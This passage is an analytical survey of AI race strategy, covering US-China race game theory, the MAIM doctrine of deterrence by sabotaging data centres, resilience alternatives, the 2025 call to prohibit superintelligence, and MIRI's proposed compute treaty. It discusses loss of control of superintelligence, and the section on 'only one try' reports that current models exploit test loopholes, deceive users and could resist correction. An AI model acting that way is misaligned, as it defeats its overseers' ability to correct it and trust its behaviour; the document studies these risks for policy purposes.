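They ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, so the percentages are just illustrations. Given that order, the dangers of a two-sided race don't change the best choice, and the case for restraint comes from doubts about decisive advantage and from the benefits of cooperation. Katzke and Futerman can't use those doubts because they have assumed a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, so they have to show that attack, loss of control and the threat to democracy would outweigh victory even for a country that raced alone.

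An example in "The Manhattan Trap" shows how hard it can be to hold back. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it thought China was less than 10% likely to go ahead. But the example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy. If those raised the total risk of building to 30%, holding back would be better.

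An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar premises. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because both would suffer the catastrophe but only one would get the prize. This follows if each government is nearly certain that the other will race, or if a government wants supremacy so much that it would race even against a rival that had stopped. Katzke and Futerman rule out the desire for supremacy by assuming that states seek security rather than domination. Many advocates of an American race would dispute that assumption about China.

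### How a race erodes safety

An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models what happens to safety once teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

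Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. The table shows the chance of disaster when each team makes its best choice given what the others do. It uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the widest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

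| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra competitors unsurprisingly increase the danger, but the effect of information is less obvious. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average by cutting corners, because it may already be comfortably ahead or hopelessly behind. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone knows everything, the leader can set its safety level to s = Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster.

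In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Sharing all information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the most capable of many teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

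This seems to count against the inspections that Katzke and Futerman want, although their inspectors would find out whether a rival was racing at all, a choice that the teams in the model don't have. The harmful knowledge is how far along the rival is. In practice, an inspector who visits a data centre may learn both. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found a similar problem in arms control, which often fails because the monitoring that would prove compliance also exposes secrets that a state needs for its security.

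### Whether China wants to race

In a trust dilemma each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so it matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence. China's main published policies suggest that it isn't. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power in one project, as a serious national effort would require.

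In a 2025 article for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world. But official thinking may be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was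 starting to talk about superintelligence.

Chinese developers also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A government that expected those models to lead to a decisive weapon would have good reason to stop their release. The releases are evidence only about current policy, which Beijing could reverse quickly.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Public plans would not reveal a secret programme, although a very large one would be hard to hide. Much of the English-language case also draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so the sources agree partly because they share evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study behind the Transformer article and is cited both by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and by Rendall and colleagues.

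### How talk of a race could start one

In another paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that almost all the people who promote the stronger versions of the story are in the West, and that many of them benefit from it. Transformer cites OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

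A company can profit from a true warning, so these interests don't show that the fear is mistaken, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence than the company's word.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the expectation of a race could be self-fulfilling. If the United States races because it expects China to, it gives China a new reason to race. The political scientist Samm Sacks saw an early sign of this in Shanghai in 2025, when the White House published a plan describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

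American policy doesn't consistently look like a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) conclude that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

A supporter of racing can accept that China would react and still want to go ahead. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, such a person has to defend the claim that racing remains the best way to make American values prevail even after rivals, and perhaps allies, have responded. Evidence that China isn't racing now doesn't refute that claim, but it makes the consequences of being wrong worse, because the United States would then have created the competitor it feared.

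### Whether China could race

China's ability to race is a separate question, and the answer differs for models and computing power. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke count two 2024 models, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, as matching the best Western ones, and another article for the Lowy Institute describes a gap that sometimes narrows and sometimes widens. But American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between each side's best systems may be larger than public tests show.

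China is further behind in computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres, while Chinese developers focus on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. That focus is partly government policy and partly a response to shortages. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it doesn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale because they have too few chips and too little money.

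A country with far less computing power than the leader can have models nearly as good, because it can learn from published methods, train on the outputs of the leader's models or steal the models. It would still need chips to run many copies of a model, so if computing power is the bottleneck in AI research, China could join a race quickly but would struggle to win it.

On this evidence, the United States has some room to hold back. China doesn't appear to be trying to build superintelligence first, and it would probably need far more computing power to do so. But its models are good enough that a change of intention could soon matter.

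### Replies to the case for restraint

One objection is that nobody could verify an agreement to hold back. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty limited to the most advanced general-purpose systems and verified by satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and devices built into chips. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), proposes that the two governments begin with talks and perhaps later create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In a trust dilemma, inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the treaty would also need penalties, because even perfect inspections would not remove the temptation to race.

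Imperfect inspections can make restraint the better choice if they catch enough cheats. With the 4-3-2-1 payoffs, suppose the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China is holding back, which is below the 50% threshold for restraint. If inspections that would catch 80% of cheats and never accuse an honest country find nothing, that chance rises to about 77%, and the United States should hold back too. If the inspections would catch only 20% of cheats, a clean result raises the chance to just 45%, and the United States should still race.

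Inspectors might not be able to do that well. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. But companies could run automated AI researchers on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers, so a country might break the agreement by changing the software a commercial data centre runs. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve until people can build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore work for some years and then become unenforceable.

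A rival may also not believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, but a government could expect superintelligence to be powerful and easy to control. That government would still face a prisoner's dilemma, and it would race whatever the United States did. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction is less of a problem, since it has no reason to race for it. China could have the same worry about the United States. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of AI dominance while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

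"The Manhattan Trap" proposes sharing safety research, even without a treaty. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. Sharing evidence of the danger could bring a rival's beliefs closer to one's own. Sharing methods of control would help even if the rival's beliefs didn't change. But safer methods would also make racing look less dangerous, which could weaken the case for holding back.

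Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety is the reply that best fits the race model. In the formula s = Δ/e, a leader with a larger margin takes more precautions. A country that races alone can also be more careful than one in a close contest, which makes racing alone look better than it does in the trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman's point about war applies here, because the lead that gives the United States time to be careful also gives China a reason to attack. The lead would also have to be long, but according to the Lowy Institute article on Chinese models, Chinese companies would probably follow closely if an American one reached superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might not use its lead to work on safety at all.

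However, the United States may not need to race in order to take some precautions. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change the American lead so little that it is unclear whether they would shrink or extend it. If that is right, fear of China is a poor reason to oppose testing and oversight now, though it might still be a reason to oppose a pause of several months.

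## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman counted an attack by a rival among the dangers of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published three months later in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on that danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They expected states to sabotage any project that tried to use superintelligence to dominate the world, and they wanted governments to turn this expectation into an orderly system of deterrence. They called the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

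The idea of attacking data centres to prevent superintelligence predates MAIM. As David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM can start without such a treaty, because states will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it.

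### A threat with or without control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives a short version of their argument. A state that builds a superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project without first working out which will happen.

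The danger depends on how quickly a country's lead in AI could grow. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Critics had pointed out that China was only months behind the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that started a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming gap in capability. They expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence.

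*Superintelligence Strategy* separates two kinds of military advantage. Subnuclear dominance is superiority in everything short of nuclear war, while the rival's nuclear deterrent still works. A strategic monopoly leaves the rival with no effective deterrent. If Fearon is right that superintelligence probably couldn't disarm a nuclear power, the leader can gain only subnuclear dominance, and a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities has less reason to risk a war over the leader's data centres. The fear of losing control of a superintelligence doesn't depend on this distinction, but it gives a government as much reason to stop its own project as to stop its rival's.

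### How a Manhattan Project could end

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considered a voluntary moratorium and rejected it, because states want these capabilities and couldn't verify that others were holding back. They also rejected the US-China commission's Manhattan Project. They pictured it as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Their map of how it could end has these branches:

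| What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|
| China sabotages the project | Escalation |
| Either country pulls ahead and loses control of the recursion | Omnicide, the death of everyone |
| The United States pulls ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | The United States crushes China |
| China pulls ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushes the United States |
| The leader keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |

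The project succeeds in only one row, where China leaves it alone, the United States wins the race, its engineers keep control, and the result is a decisive weapon. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met, the project would succeed about 24% of the time.

The map gives no probabilities, and some of its arrows are questionable. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz finds the map too pessimistic. It assumes that China would take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war before anyone had built it. States have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when these made strategic sense, and a successful strike doesn't always lead to escalation. The last row is also doubtful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect Beijing to treat the attempt itself as a severe escalation even if the balance of power has hardly changed, but a government might equally be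 relieved that the attempt had failed.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM is already the default and that governments should maintain it deliberately. They argue that it is the default because large AI projects are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and be very difficult to cool or enlarge, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

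*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes maintaining deterrence mostly by making attacks predictable and limited. Each side should know how the other would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Companies should build their largest data centres far from cities, as governments did with missile silos. States should agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

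*Superintelligence Strategy* says states should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. That would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where proof of compliance also exposes secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the standoff to postpone superintelligence until states have a better arrangement, and don't intend it to last for decades.

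Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who are harder to deter, by treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Governments would license sales, track the chips and catch smugglers, while companies would protect their models from theft and misuse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives this part some support from game theory, since shared risks such as misuse could lead rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. Competitiveness covers domestic production of chips and drones, and laws for AI agents.

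Nonproliferation requires companies to keep criminals out of their systems, but deterrence by sabotage depends on foreign governments still being able to enter them. In a review of the debate for IAPS, Delaney accepts this and suggests that supporters of MAIM should not pursue the highest grade of cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted laboratories that even China could not penetrate.

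### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and find most of them missing or uncertain for AI. The most important differences fall into four groups.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | A launch is unmistakable | Companies automate research by degrees |
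| Reliable intelligence | The target sees the missiles coming and knows who sent them | Spies have to judge what a rival's software can do |
| A workable threat | Retaliation would almost certainly get through | Sabotage might only cause a delay |
| A limit on escalation | Hardly any, which is why both sides avoid starting | A ladder of small steps, but the target may hit back hard |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison. They write that MAIM is a system of preemption, like the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state disables the dangerous project before it is complete, so the state doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and its enemy doesn't need to know where the attack came from. This answers two of the seven points, survivable retaliation and attribution.

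The answer on attribution conflicts with another purpose Hendrycks and Khoja give early sabotage, which is to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival knows that someone sent it. Training runs often go wrong on their own, and *Superintelligence Strategy* counts this as useful cover for covert attacks. But if the rival mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure, the sabotage delays its project without giving it a reason to stop.

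### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes a red line at the recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis considers this line too late, because very little separates a permitted use, such as AI that writes software by itself, from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Abecassis also considers it too blurred, because a country can approach it in steps so small that none would justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

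Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the line between AI-assisted and fully automated research is blurry. METR found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic while people were still in charge. No particular speed-up marks the point when research becomes fully automated, and a company could keep a few people in the process to stay on the permitted side of the line.

A line based on what models can do has different problems. Abecassis notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be, and that they keep improving it after training.

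Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about deterrence in general, and Abecassis's own example, American policy on Taiwan, is deliberately ambiguous. But everyone would notice a national blackout or an invasion of Taiwan, so the ambiguity is about how the United States would respond. A rival might also be unsure whether a recursion had begun.

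Hendrycks and Khoja say that months or years would be long enough to respond. In *AI 2027*, four months pass between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. In that time, a government could carry out an attack it had already prepared, but it would find it harder to notice the recursion, convince its own leaders, issue a warning and then escalate one step at a time.

If the recursion is too close to superintelligence to be a useful line, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to support earlier lines. Abecassis would start with earlier lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders can observe. This would delay some of AI's benefits, and the policy would resemble a ban on advanced AI more than a balance between countries that are both developing it.

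### What rivals can see

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies would focus on chips and data centres, which are easy to count, and could miss new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, which may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals. Spies would also have to follow research at a dozen or more laboratories in the United States alone, and a state that feared sabotage would spread false information about its progress. Spying is itself provocative, because the same access lets a rival steal the work.

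Access alone doesn't solve the problem either. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would have less help, though it might read messages that METR never saw.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has started a recursion, and that an intelligence service would detect 90% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that had not started a recursion, but waiting for better evidence might mean acting too late.

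Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the plan for getting them circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses the line, but they can't tell whether it has without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and develop into verification. That seems possible, since they describe security at most laboratories as very lax. However, crude intelligence-gathering can support only simple limits, such as one on the size of data centres, because it can't show whether the AI inside is doing research or answering customers' questions.

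### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state can deter by denial, making the forbidden act likely to fail, or by punishment, which harms whoever commits the act even if it succeeds. Sabotage aimed only at an AI project is denial. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of such sabotage gives a state little reason to hold back, because the state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it.

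Suppose a state values winning the race at 100 points and its project costs 10. If it loses only those 10 points when the project fails, it will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the rival also inflicts 50 points of other harm whenever it stops the project, a chance above 60% is enough to deter the state. Punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage, but it also extends the conflict beyond AI, which the escalation ladder was meant to put off for as long as possible.

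Sabotage seems unlikely to be 90% reliable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Developers can also restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed the projects and did not stop them.

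Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Hardening a project against attack takes money and time, and threats tied to the recursion would push developers towards less dangerous methods. They add that AI hardware supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

A delay is more useful than Abecassis allows, at least against a state that wants to dominate. Sabotage that set American companies back six months would remove nearly all of their lead over China, and with it most of the hope of a strategic monopoly. But it would also produce the close race that Aschenbrenner feared, making it more likely that somebody loses control of AI. Sabotage would reduce the risks of both domination and loss of control only if the delay led to an agreement under which both sides slow down.

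### How far it could escalate

Rehman and colleagues doubted that anyone would believe the threat. Mazarr later restated the objection, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can partly answer this, because they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and a single frontier project is far more concentrated than a whole industry. Their answer is weaker if automated researchers can run on the chips that serve customers, because a saboteur would then have to target the whole industry.

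Cyberattacks may not stay limited either. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as proof that vague red lines work. But it is evidence of that only if it deters cyberattacks, and in that case it protects American data centres as well as the power grid, so China can't credibly threaten to sabotage the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a quiet attack on one training run would fall below the American threshold, but an attack that small is also less likely to stop the project.

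The RAND critics feared above all that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could attack without a doctrine, and clear escalation ladders and remote data centres would make such an attack less dangerous. But under MAIM, states would also prepare attacks, advertise them and leave their own projects exposed. This would reduce the overall risk only if governments also adopted the safeguards, which are much harder to adopt than the threats.

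Mowshowitz argues that MAIM exists only if each power takes superintelligence seriously, expects others to attack an attempt to build it, and thinks the attack would either succeed or end in total war. Few of the powers have expressed such beliefs. North Korea got its nuclear weapons by betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

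Delaney's review for IAPS gives rough probabilities for the descriptive claim. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are personal judgments and cover only China. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia could therefore have a reason to attack even under a balance that the United States and China accepted.

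### Resilience in place of threats

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, has since proposed an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium" in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM each side plans to strike first. Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. Above all, it would disperse and defend its data centres and prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents.

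Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no one could gain absolute power at any single moment. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built. METR's finding makes steady progress in AI itself look less certain, but his point about laboratories and factories still holds.

In April 2026, RAND published a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to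 leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also for RAND, adds the economic argument that the countries that handle accidents and misuse best may gain the most from AI over the long run.

Resilience works best if takeoff is slow, because defenders need time to see each new weapon and respond to it. It does less to address loss of control. Mazarr's plan includes alignment work, but outsiders can't shut down a well-defended data centre if its owner is about to make a catastrophic mistake. MAIM keeps that option open but creates a standing risk of war. Someone who expects a takeoff of several years therefore has good reason to prefer resilience. The case for accepting MAIM's threats is stronger if takeoff is likely to last only a few months and developers are unlikely to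 keep control.

Governments can't easily try one approach and then switch to the other. A state would disperse and fortify its data centres before a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals should treat such hardening as confirmation of hostile intent if the state also refuses to negotiate or allow inspections. If the United States adopted the Rideout strategy while China was following the logic of MAIM, protecting American data centres could give China its strongest reason to attack before the work was finished.

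## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had rejected a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify that others were holding back. Seven months later, on October 22, 2025, a large group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the call. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so.

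The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The republished press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), omits "significantly" and uses "most" instead of "essentially all". Only the press release's looser wording would cover a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks.

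The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The total later passed 71,000, including about 5,000 from a parallel petition. Such a varied group could agree partly because the text is short and doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or whose public would have to approve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In effect, developers would have to convince scientists that a superintelligence will be safe before building it.

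### Why the target is superintelligence

In its previous open letter, in March 2023, FLI called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause would have stopped the products companies were about to sell. The 2025 statement does not restrict existing AI, and FLI recommends controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, so people who want AI to find new drugs can sign it.

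There is also a reason in principle to exempt narrow tools. Loss of control is a danger only if a system can defeat people's attempts to stop it, and a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't. But many of today's most useful tools are general models, which developers hope to improve until they reach superintelligence. A prohibition that spares these tools has to stop their improvement at some point before then.

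### What the polls measured

FLI published a poll along with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would be far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

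The headline result was that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That total combines about 34% who wanted development to wait until the technology was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 30% who wanted it never to happen. Only the first group holds the position in the statement. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible". About 11% would leave the matter to normal business processes, and others weren't sure.

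Many respondents also supported several policies at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. At least as many supported regulating it "like software", although most software reaches the market without government approval. At least 28% of the sample must therefore have supported both. Among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 72% opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured whether respondents had already heard the case for worrying.

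A paper on the moratorium wrongly cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the 64%. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared more than two years before the statement, and its 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, which is different from supporting prohibition. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026 was about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offers better support, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. There is strong evidence that Americans want slower, more regulated AI, but much less of it concerns superintelligence in particular.

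### The argument from having only one try

The most forceful case for a prohibition is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, summarizes the argument.

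Developers train a modern AI by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read a goal from those numbers or set one by hand. Training models on longer tasks makes them better at pursuing goals, but these may not be the goals developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented calorie-free sweeteners. Current models exploit loopholes in their tests and deceive users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

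Developers can correct such faults in a weak model, but a superintelligence could resist correction, as Bostrom had argued. The control methods developers had practised on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system stronger than any they had tested.

This last step is the hardest to answer, and its strength depends on the takeoff. Developers can test their methods on something close to the real case if each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, but not if capability jumps. The conclusion that everyone would certainly die also requires that no method would work, even with help from earlier AI. AI companies hope to automate research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but they doubt it because an AI capable enough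 to solve the problem may be too capable to trust.

Their policy doesn't require certainty of extinction, because they consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This argument is a sounder basis for policy than the certainty in the book's title. But they still have to show that a halt would reduce the risk enough to justify its drawbacks, which by their own account include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and new powers that governments could abuse.

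### The treaty that MIRI drafted

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that every other country would be pressured to join. The main limit in their proposed treaty is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
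| Below 10^22 | Free |

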